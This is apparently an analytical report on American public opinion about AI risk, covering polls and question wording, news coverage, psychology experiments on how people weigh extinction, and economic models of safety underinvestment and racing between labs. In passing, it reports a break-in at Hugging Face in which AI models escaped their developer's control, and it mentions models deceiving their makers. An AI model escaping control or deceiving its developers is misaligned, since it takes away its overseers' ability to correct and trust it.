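AI's effect on the races for Congress is harder to judge. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined the two, so it did not separate voters angry about electricity bills from voters afraid of extinction. More people cited corruption, the cost of living, the war and immigration enforcement. The president was also unpopular. Pew Research Center's *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (2026) reports that a month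 before the election, 44% of voters thought of their vote as one against Donald Trump, whose approval rating was 30%.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants much stricter rules on AI, guesses that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth largest cause of the swing. Some people in the AI industry attribute the result to Trump alone. Wiblin's guess may well be right, but it is hard to test because AI, the president and the cost of living all pushed votes in the same direction.

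The election records of political groups that spent money on AI policy do not settle the question either. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 10 of the 17 congressional candidates backed by Public First, which favours strict rules, won their elections. Leading the Future, which opposes such rules, did better, as 41 of its 48 candidates won, but it had backed many candidates in safe seats.

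Some new members of Congress want strong measures on AI, including Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect for Michigan, who favours a pause. But people who voted for him were also choosing his policies on health care and taxes, so his win doesn't show how many of them support a pause. A ballot question about AI development itself, such as whether companies should need a licence to train the most capable models, would be a much better test of public opinion on AI.

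### How the question and the sponsor change the answer

Polls published within a year of one another appear to conflict on how many Americans fear extinction, want AI to slow down or worry about their jobs. Much of the conflict comes from how the questions were worded. One of the polls below, reported in The New Republic's *Democrats Are Missing a Huge Opportunity to Win Working-Class Voters*, was a survey of 2,511 working-class voters for Working Families Power, a campaign group.

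| Subject | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 33% see a high risk that AI will cause human extinction (ABC, *Washington Post* and Ipsos) | 64% think it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival (Shor) |
| Speed | 64% say AI is developing too fast, with "about right" and "too slow" as alternatives (AP-NORC) | About 80% prefer careful development to rapid development (Fox News) |
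| Own job | 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete (Gallup) | 62% of working-class voters worry that AI could affect their job, their household income or the jobs of people close to them (Working Families Power) |

In the first row, Shor's figure includes people who think a threat is only somewhat likely, and "could pose a threat" is a weaker claim than a high risk of extinction. Both figures are fair answers to the questions asked, but a headline saying that two-thirds of Americans expect AI to wipe out humanity would be false.

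Fox News gave voters only two options, so people content with the current pace had to pick one, and most of them probably chose caution. AP-NORC offered a middle answer, which 27% took. AP-NORC's figure is lower even though its poll came ten months later, after the summer's incidents, which suggests that the wording mattered more than the date. The working-class voters in the last row were asked about a much wider range of effects, and they may also have had more to lose than the average worker.

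Some poll sponsors have an interest in the result. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members' work AI could replace, commissioned a poll on AI and copyright. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports the campaign's conclusion that the subject was a "vote-moving issue". The AP-NORC poll, which the campaign did not commission, supports part of the result. About eight in ten adults thought it highly important that the government keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. This does not show that the issue moves votes, because people can support a rule without basing their vote on it.

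A sponsor can influence a poll most easily by choosing what to ask. Working Families Power asked whether people agreed that AI "should work for working people, not just make billionaires richer". Few people would be likely to defend the opposite, and 73% agreed. The group also reported a more neutral finding, that 73% were concerned about AI job losses, which is close to what others found with different questions. The wording of a question is therefore a better guide to its value than the sponsor's name.

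### What news stories are about

Most detailed studies of AI news coverage predate ChatGPT and describe a press that mainly reported on products. *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, examined 760 articles published over eight months by six British news outlets. Nearly 60% were about an industry product, announcement or initiative. A third of the people and organisations cited came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and about six times as many as from government. Nearly 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk.

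In *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (2019), Ching-Hua Chuan and two colleagues studied AI coverage in five newspapers between 2009 and 2018. Business and technology were the main topics. Journalists mentioned benefits more often than risks, but described the risks more specifically.

Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, who had convened the 2009 Asilomar panel, studied thirty years of AI coverage in *The New York Times* for *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They paid people online to rate paragraphs that mentioned AI. Coverage was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, but worries about losing control of AI, ethics and jobs had become more common in the last few years of the period.

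A later study suggests that ChatGPT did not immediately turn the press against AI. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Lu Xian and colleagues, 2024) used software to sort 24,827 articles from January 2018 to November 2023 by topic and tone. The tone was mostly neutral to positive, especially in business stories, and less favourable in stories about regulation and security. Software that scores tone can miss worrying coverage, however, because an article can describe a frightening possibility in neutral language.

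These studies show that products and business dominated coverage, but they only partly show which harms readers hear about. A story about regulation, for example, may concern a biased hiring tool or the end of humanity. Fast and Horvitz came closest to separating these kinds of harm, because they counted loss of control apart from ethics and jobs. All four studies end well before 2026, so they don't describe current coverage.

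The finding about sources may hold up better now than the finding about tone. If reporters rely heavily on industry sources, coverage will tend to be promotional as long as those sources are promoting products. In 2026 executives and employees of the same companies were calling for a slower pace, so reporters could write alarming stories from the same sources. That would help explain how the subject reached the front pages so fast. It would also mean that the companies still strongly influenced what readers heard about the danger.

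### Whether coverage leads opinion

The theory of agenda-setting gives good reason to expect news coverage to affect how people rank AI among other issues. According to this theory, the news affects which subjects people think about, even where it does not change their opinions on them. In a classic study of the 1968 presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw compared the issues that undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, thought most important with the issues that the news media covered most. The two rankings were almost identical.

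AI looks like a strong candidate for this effect because almost nobody has seen an AI system escape from a test, whereas drivers notice the price of petrol without reading a newspaper. Pew's measure of concern barely moved for three years, but Shor's measure of salience jumped in a week when nothing had changed in most people's daily lives. People who were already worried seem to have started treating the worry as important because others were talking about it.

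The polls cannot show that news stories were the cause. The resignation that preceded the jump spread on social media, so many people may have heard of it before any newspaper reported it. An event can also lead to both coverage and concern without one causing the other. Concern rose between 2022 and 2023, when journalists were writing far more about AI, but also when millions of people first used a chatbot and could judge for themselves how it might affect their work.

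Public opinion can also influence news coverage, since editors commission more stories on subjects that readers care about. CBS, Fox, NBC, ABC, *The Washington Post* and the Associated Press all sponsored or co-sponsored surveys that asked about AI, and then reported the results as news. A burst of polls showing public alarm therefore partly reflects what newsrooms chose to ask about.

Most of these polls also survey different people each time, months or a year apart. They can show that a population's answers changed, but not whether the people who changed their minds had read the stories. A study that surveyed the same people every week and recorded what they read and watched would come closer to showing this. Even then, people who choose to read about AI risk may already be growing worried about it, so researchers also run experiments that assign the stories at random.

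## Experiments on what makes people attend to AI risk

Experiments can separate causes that polls do not, because the researcher decides who reads what. Few experiments have been about AI. The usual psychological explanation for the neglect of AI risk relies instead on older experiments about birds, lists of names and a staged seizure, and on the assumption that people think about AI in the same way.

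### Findings borrowed from general psychology

Scope neglect is the tendency to give a problem about the same weight whatever its size. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups of Americans how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. On average, people offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. They seem to have based their answers on the image of an oil-soaked bird and ignored the number of birds. If people treat human deaths similarly, a danger to everyone alive will not get much more attention than a danger to one city.

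Vivid events can seem more common than they are, because people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1973) played people recorded lists of names in which either the men or the women were more famous. The more famous group had slightly fewer names, but 80 of 99 listeners thought it had more. Nobody can remember an AI catastrophe, so by this reasoning one will seem less likely than it is.

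Diffusion of responsibility means that people feel less need to act when others could act instead. John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968) had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms, then played a recording of what sounded like one of them having a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of the students who thought nobody else was listening went for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear. An AI researcher has thousands of colleagues and may assume that some of them are dealing with the risks. But unlike the students, who had only a couple of minutes and could not see what anyone else was doing, a researcher choosing a subject has months and can look up how few people study AI risk.

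### How people judge extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, came closer to the subject by asking about human extinction from any cause. They described three outcomes, adapted from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Most participants ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those participants whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

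Parfit compared peace, a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third was greater than the difference between the first and second, because humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe but would lose its whole future in the larger one. Only 23% of the British participants agreed with him. Other groups read altered versions, and a larger share of those participants found extinction uniquely bad in this sense.

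| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras, not people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

The zebra and sterility versions gave readers fewer human deaths to think about. Their higher figures suggest that in the standard version people concentrate on the victims, and by that measure losing 80% of humanity is already nearly as bad as losing all of it. (In the American sample, the sterility result could be due to chance.)

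It is reasonable to care most about the victims, but many participants had probably not thought about the future at all. The reminder contained little that they could not have worked out for themselves, yet it doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Some of that increase may have come from participants giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

Schubert and colleagues put the standard question to people whose main cause was reducing existential risk, and 24 of 28 found extinction uniquely bad. That belief may have drawn them to the cause, or they may have picked it up from people they met through it.

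In a follow-up, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. That question mentioned no other issue. A different group ranked reducing extinction risk against seven other issues and on average put it behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Polls on AI show the same gap between how concerned people say they are and how much priority they give the issue.

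The median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but said it would have to reach 30% before preventing it should come first. Ignorance of the odds therefore does not explain the low ranking. Coleman and colleagues tried to lower that threshold by countering scope neglect. They first asked one group how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it should be the top priority. This group then set a median threshold of 9.5% for extinction, compared with 20% in a group that was not asked about the city. But it gave extinction no higher priority relative to health care, education and other issues than the other group did.

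A 10-to-15-minute lesson on weighing a harm's size by its probability did not change people's priorities either, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.

These results count against the idea that people would put extinction first if they understood the numbers. They don't entirely rule out scope neglect, because even after the city question, 63% of participants set the threshold for putting extinction first above their own estimate of the risk. People may also think it more important to help those who are suffering now, which the experiments did not test closely.

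### Giving experts something to read

Field ran one of the few experiments on AI experts. Each participant answered the survey questions and read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings. Stuart Russell's explained the alignment problem, Bill Joy's was an older essay mostly about other technologies, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's described a dramatic near future. The fourth was the baseline, a *Wired* article about blocking malicious uses of AI that mentioned neither extinction nor AGI. Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

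Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the increase was not statistically significant. Participants liked Russell's text best. Field suggests that experts hold coherent worldviews that are hard to shift, and some of the comments are consistent with this. One participant complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

This experiment was too small to show that arguments don't work. Only 87 of the 111 participants continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest change in their views. The reading also took less than five minutes. Field's survey found that the experts who knew least about safety research were the least worried, and this experiment found no evidence that a single short text closes that gap. A month of reading, or a conversation with a respected colleague, might have a larger effect.

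The choice of text may matter too. *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* describes how two supporters of safety research asked 28 machine-learning researchers to rate several introductions to the subject. The researchers preferred technical pieces, mostly by people in their own field, and disliked philosophical arguments and an emphasis on fear. But they rated how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each piece, not whether it made them pay more attention to AI risk. As readers pointed out in the comments, the favourite was a series of posts that hardly discussed existential risk, so it may have been popular because researchers could agree with it without believing anything alarming.

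### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

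*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports on an event attended by about 180 people, 89 of whom answered the same anonymous questions before and after. Their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from about 51% to 57%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but only because people chose from seven ranges and the middle person moved up by one. Most respondents (61%) did not change their answer.

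| How much they had heard about the subject before | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One other person had heard nothing about it before.) These results roughly fit the unfamiliarity explanation, since arguments should matter most to people who have not heard them before. The fall among experts comes from two people, too few to show that experts in general became less worried.

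It is unclear how far the result applies beyond this audience, because people chose to attend a talk with that title. Before it began, 93% of the 89 already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The newcomers were also unusual in arriving about as worried as people who had read a great deal, whereas in Field's survey people who knew less tended to worry less. Newcomers who found the idea silly probably stayed at home.

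The study also had no control group, so nobody knows how answers would have changed without the talk. After an hour of hearing about extinction, people may sense which answer the organisers wanted, even in an anonymous poll. The organisers could have asked a random half of the audience to answer the second set of questions before the talk instead of after it. If their answers had also risen, the talk would not have been the cause. A survey some months later would have shown whether the change lasted.

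Soares also had a stake in the result. He runs an organisation that campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, he was promoting his own book, and he helped to write the study that found his talk persuasive. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and he and Kestin published the unfavourable result for experts and discuss the self-selected audience and the social pressure. But the study is better evidence that the case will persuade some interested newcomers than that it would persuade the public.

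Wilson's test in *Effective AI Outreach* has similar problems. He gave 100 people one of four short explanations of AI risk, and 79% said it had made them more concerned. The exercise took about three minutes on average. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, had no control group and recruited 20 of the participants from friends and family. He also asked people whether the text had changed their minds instead of measuring their views before and after. They could choose from three degrees of greater concern but only one answer for less concern, which may have led people towards the expected reply.

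### Messages and a real incident

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI, drawn from 18 messages on six themes, and asked which in each set was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. The study did not measure whether the messages changed people's minds.

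The method only ranks messages against one another, so it does not measure whether a message about extinction or jobs would persuade anyone or lead them to sign a petition. Trippenbach and colleagues, most of whom work for organisations that want more public engagement with AI risks, attribute the result to people's reluctance to think about death, poor grasp of exponential growth and preference for subjects that affect their own lives. The message test did not check any of these explanations.

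They also ran it in October 2025, before the public knew of a real case of AI models escaping their developer's control. The break-in at Hugging Face allowed a rough test of how people respond to such a case. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to groups of conservatives and liberals, who registered their reactions as they listened. In the first round, the argument for catastrophic risk was based on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

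For the second round, the firm replaced the three executives with an account of the break-in. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that this had "a sizable persuasive effect", and that dangers which had sounded like scaremongering now seemed plausible. The availability heuristic predicts this result. But the report gives no figures, and the firm also changed other parts of the script, such as adding an admission that the subject sounds like science fiction, so any of these changes could have helped.

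Most participants had not heard of the break-in before their session, which may partly explain why AI did not become a leading issue for voters in the weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Participants in the first round supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so persuading people of the danger may matter less for policy than campaigners think.

### The case that extinction talk crowds out other harms

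A frightening message that catches people's attention may draw it away from other risks. Critics complained of this even before ChatGPT. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom tell "wonderful stories" about superintelligence, which make it easy to talk about even though it is not necessarily the greatest risk. Safety advocates and their critics can therefore both appeal to the psychology of vivid examples. Advocates say that people cannot picture a catastrophe that has never happened, while critics say that films and thought experiments have made it too easy to picture.

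In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay that disputes the editorial, also quotes critics who thought claims of AI doom were closer to religion than to research. Some critics add that talk of future doom suits technology companies because it distracts people from present harms. A company loses little when people argue about a machine it may build in ten years, but it may have to pay compensation or withdraw a product when they argue about what it sells now.

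Silva and Oduro describe how a preference for catastrophic risks could spread through institutions. Frontier developers' safety policies influence which tests people build, and those tests influence which research gets funded and published. They also quote people who rank the dangers outright. When an interviewer asked Tegmark about harms such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter".

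*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* presents a version of the complaint from poorer countries, arguing that rich countries' talk of extinction encourages investment in a digital economy whose injustices fall on people elsewhere. The article also cites a House of Lords committee that did not rule out a catastrophe but warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, disinformation and child abuse material.

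### Testing for distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that talk of existential risk draws public attention away from present harms. In three experiments in 2024, they divided 10,800 people in the United States and Britain into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about existential risk from AI, one about its present harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were or how much they would matter.

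Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In every group, people thought these harms were more likely than a catastrophe.

One result from the second experiment pointed the other way. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of tests, the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The third experiment was larger and found a small difference in the opposite direction, well within the range of chance. Since Hoes and Gilardi had planned to test 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, one near miss is not surprising.

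This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people stop caring about discrimination. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines, because participants saw the headlines only once and answered straight away. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes stated the conclusion more cautiously than in the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

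Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined why some Americans rejected the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Many argued that other threats were more imminent, which suggests that concern about present problems reduced their concern about extinction.

### Funders, conferences and lawmakers

A reader can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about biased hiring software, but a foundation has a fixed budget for grants. Its staff could care about discrimination as much as before and still move money from work on discrimination to work on extinction, so crowding out could happen without any of the changes in attitude that Hoes and Gilardi looked for. The people who make such decisions are also few and follow the debate closely, so a sample of the general public is a poor guide to how they respond to it.

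Safety papers overtook ethics papers at conferences in 2025, but the number of ethics papers was still growing. The share of ethics papers that appeared at specialist ethics conferences fell from 40% in 2020–22 to 32% in 2023–25, according to Silva and Oduro's data. This is evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that safety research drives ethics research out of the main conferences. The data don't show how many more ethics papers people would have written without the grants and jobs available in safety.

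Lawmakers have limited time, so a committee that uses its only AI hearing of the season to discuss rogue agents cannot use it to discuss software that sets wages. But the hearing may persuade members that AI needs rules, and a law that makes companies report serious incidents could help people with either concern. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that such worries generally reinforce one another, while granting that distraction sometimes happens.

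Researchers could test this more directly by giving a random half of a group of grant officers or legislative staff something to read about extinction, then asking the whole group to divide a fixed budget or limited agenda time. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's main tests could rate every danger as serious without having to choose between them.

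## Economic models of underinvestment in safety

A company can understand a danger and still spend too little on preventing it, because most of the damage would fall on other people. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil describes AI risk as an externality of this kind in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024).

### A developer that bears 1% of the loss

This example is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A developer spends $x$ on safety. A disaster would cost everyone together $L$, and the developer would bear a share $a$ of that. Without any safety spending the probability of a disaster is $p_0$. Spending lowers it to

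$$p = p_0 e^{-kx}$$

where $k$ measures how well the money works. The developer wants to make its total expected cost, $x + aLp$, as small as possible, so it keeps spending while another dollar lowers its expected loss by more than a dollar. One more dollar lowers that loss by $kaLp$. The developer therefore stops when $kaLp = 1$, which leaves a risk of

$$p = \frac{1}{kaL}$$

Society bears the entire loss, so its $a$ is 1 and its best remaining risk is $1/(kL)$. A developer that bears 1% of the loss accepts 100 times that risk.

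Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion, its initial probability is 10%, and every $1 billion of safety spending halves the risk.

| Share of the loss that the decision-maker bears | Safety spending | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (society) | $9.4 billion | 0.014% |
| 1% | $2.8 billion | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | Nothing | 10% |

The developer in the middle row saves $6.6 billion by stopping early, which adds about $143 billion to society's expected loss. It spends nearly a third of what society would choose to spend on safety, but the remaining risk is a hundred times the level society would choose.

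The formula fails in the bottom row, where it gives a remaining risk of 14% even though the risk started at 10%. Whenever $kaLp_0$ is 1 or less, the first dollar of safety spending saves the developer at most a dollar, so the developer spends nothing and the risk stays at $p_0$. The formula also fails if some of the risk would remain however much the developer spent, or if safety research depends more on time than on money.

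A company cannot pay more in damages than it has, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent a disaster larger than one that would already bankrupt it. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Its executives have a personal reason to prevent extinction, since they would die too, but an executive who considers only his own life ignores the deaths of eight billion other people.

### The race to be first

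The developer in the example has no rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI when caution slows them down.

Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of $c - s$ wins. Its AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth $1 - e$, where $e$ is the teams' hostility to one another. When $e = 1$, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

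Take two teams that know neither their own capability nor the other's. If both choose the same $s$, each has an even chance of winning. Now suppose that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $es$ more to it than losing, so it gains $\varepsilon es/\mu$. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of $\varepsilon$, which costs it $\varepsilon/2$. The gain and the cost balance when

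$$s = \frac{\mu}{2e}$$

This level is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. With $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, both teams choose $s = 0.5$, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If differences in skill mattered twice as much ($\mu = 2$), cutting corners would help a team so little that both would choose complete safety.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when $\mu = 1$:

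| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, hostility 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two, hostility 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five, hostility 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More hostility between teams always raises the risk. Adding teams usually raises it too, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take chances, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals.

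Surprisingly, teams in the model are safest when none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. However, each team chooses its level of safety only once, so it cannot respond to what its rivals do.

### When rivals can respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and whenever the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and self-interest alone can make them slow down. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can be an equilibrium, so the result depends largely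 on what each firm expects the other to do.

In this model, unlike the older one, openness helps. A firm that can hide its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, so it is more tempted to break an informal truce. This model is probably the better guide to whether companies should disclose their internal AI models, since real companies do watch and respond to one another. But firms slow down only for a danger they believe in, so the model gives little reason for optimism if executives think the danger is small.

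Other models have bleaker results. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) analyses the contest between the United States and China as a race in which the prospect of shared ruin deters neither side. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the market is large enough, they race even though they expect reaching artificial general intelligence to leave them worse off. Wioletta Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that dropped out would still suffer any catastrophe its rivals caused, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

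This model would explain how an executive can sincerely warn about AI, ask for regulation and keep racing. A rule that binds everyone would free the company from a race it doesn't want. But an executive who wants rules that keep out smaller competitors could behave the same way, so the model can't be used to tell whether an executive is sincere.

### How much of the problem is the race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate two reasons for labs going too fast. The first is an externality, in which each of three labs counts only a third of the danger its research adds for the industry. The second is the contest for a commercial prize, which rewards a lab for arriving first even though somebody will win the prize anyway.

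| What drives the labs | Time to reach AI that surpasses human scientists | Chance of catastrophe on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Externality and contest | 18 months | 75% |
| Externality only | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest only | Not stated | 33% |
| Neither (one rule sets the pace for all labs) | 69 months | 6% |

The contest and the labs' disregard for two-thirds of the danger multiply each other's effect on risk. A lab that ignores that much of the danger will take more risk for any given prize, so removing either cause eliminates much of the excess risk. The contest accounts for 91% of the excess if it is removed first and 39% if it is removed second.

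These percentages are not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at that speed. If the labs are really racing for some other reason, such as fear of China, the calculation wrongly attributes its effect to the contest. The model supports the narrower conclusion that impatience for profits and the externality are together far too weak to produce such a fast race, so something else must cause it.

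Gan's model also includes only the labs' own losses and leaves out customers and the public. Even the coordinated pace is therefore the one that suits the industry, and it may not be what society would choose.

### When safety helps a firm to compete

Competition can also push firms towards more safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of travel agencies that build chatbots on the same language model. If an agency's chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. An agency that trains its chatbot to make fewer mistakes lowers its costs and takes business from the others. Part of its gain comes at its rivals' expense, so agencies in Tsoy's model generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profits.

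The company that supplies the language model may still spend too little on safety. Its improvements help every agency, but it negotiates a fee with each one separately and collects only part of the benefit. The agencies would sometimes gain by jointly paying for more safety, but they don't do so when each negotiates separately. In the economic model, a legal minimum for safety never reduces investment, though too strict a minimum could drive the supplier out of the market.

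Tsoy deals only with ordinary errors and excludes catastrophes. This matters because the mechanism depends on customers noticing which firms are careful. Customers can notice bad advice about a refund, but they cannot compare two models' chances of escaping human control next year, so a firm that lowers this chance wins few customers by doing so.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can lead a firm to release a system too early, to get ahead of its rivals, or too late, because it waits for them to discover the problems at their own expense. Early release is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar, which is worrying for language models because the leading ones are built with much the same methods.

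### Liability and common rules

The obvious remedy in the formula at the start of the section is to raise $a$, the developer's share of the loss. Weil would do this through tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) offers legislators a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes they cause. Under strict liability, a company pays even if it took reasonable care, so victims don't have to prove what went wrong inside the company.

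Bankruptcy limits what this can achieve. If a developer worth $1 trillion causes a $10 trillion disaster, it can pay at most a tenth of the loss, so by the formula it will accept at least ten times the risk society would choose. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) published a proposal to make all frontier developers jointly pay whatever the responsible one cannot. The reckless company would still lose no more than it has, but its rivals would have a strong reason to monitor it, as Lawfare points out.

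Liability could not be enforced after human extinction, because no defendants or courts would remain. Liability for smaller accidents could still help if the precautions that prevent them also prevent extinction. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, concludes that legal safeguards are also needed before any harm occurs, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers investigate and reduce the risks.

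Liability also does not remove the commercial prize that labs compete for. The "contest only" row of Gan's table roughly describes a perfect liability rule, under which each lab takes into account all the danger from its own research. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 33%, which is still more than five times the chance under a common speed limit.

The models differ on whether one company can help by slowing down alone. UChicago Harris reports that in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, a firm that believably commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals may partly match the slowdown or speed up, depending on the size of the prize, and one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all labs. In practice, it is hard to make a voluntary commitment believable because a company can withdraw it when it becomes expensive, as Anthropic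 did with its commitment to pause.

Publishing every finding immediately would also end the race in Gan's model, because no lab could get ahead. Real companies would publish late and withhold some work, and foreign rivals could read what they did publish. The model also leaves out people who might deliberately use the findings to cause harm.

### Credit in academic research

Similar reasoning applies to university researchers, even though they don't sell products. If two groups are working on the same method, the one that publishes first gets most of the credit. A group that spends three extra months studying how people might misuse the method could publish second, while the benefit of its caution would go to strangers. As in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, safety work slows competitors down, but here they are competing for reputation.

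Progress in capabilities is also easier to measure. A researcher with a new training method can test it on a standard benchmark and show reviewers a higher score. No such score exists for the claim that a future system will not deceive its makers. A hiring committee with two hundred applications to read will find the benchmark score easier to judge than the safety claim.

Researchers who show that something could go wrong also struggle to get credit for it. If developers act on the warning and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the danger was real, and if they ignore it and nothing happens, the researcher looks like an alarmist. Only a disaster would prove the warning right, and claiming credit then would be inappropriate.

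Nobody seems to have tested this account directly, and paper counts support only part of it. Conferences publish far more papers on red-teaming, where success is measured as a percentage, than on controlling a misaligned model. But ETO found that safety articles receive more citations than AI articles in general. Academic rewards therefore seem weak for safety questions that are hard to measure, rather than for safety as a whole.

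All basic research, including research on new capabilities, benefits people who did not pay for it. But a company will often pay for a capabilities result, or hire the person who found it, because it can sell the resulting product. A safety result that protects the public equally from every developer's systems gives no developer an advantage it can sell.

### What a 1% risk is worth

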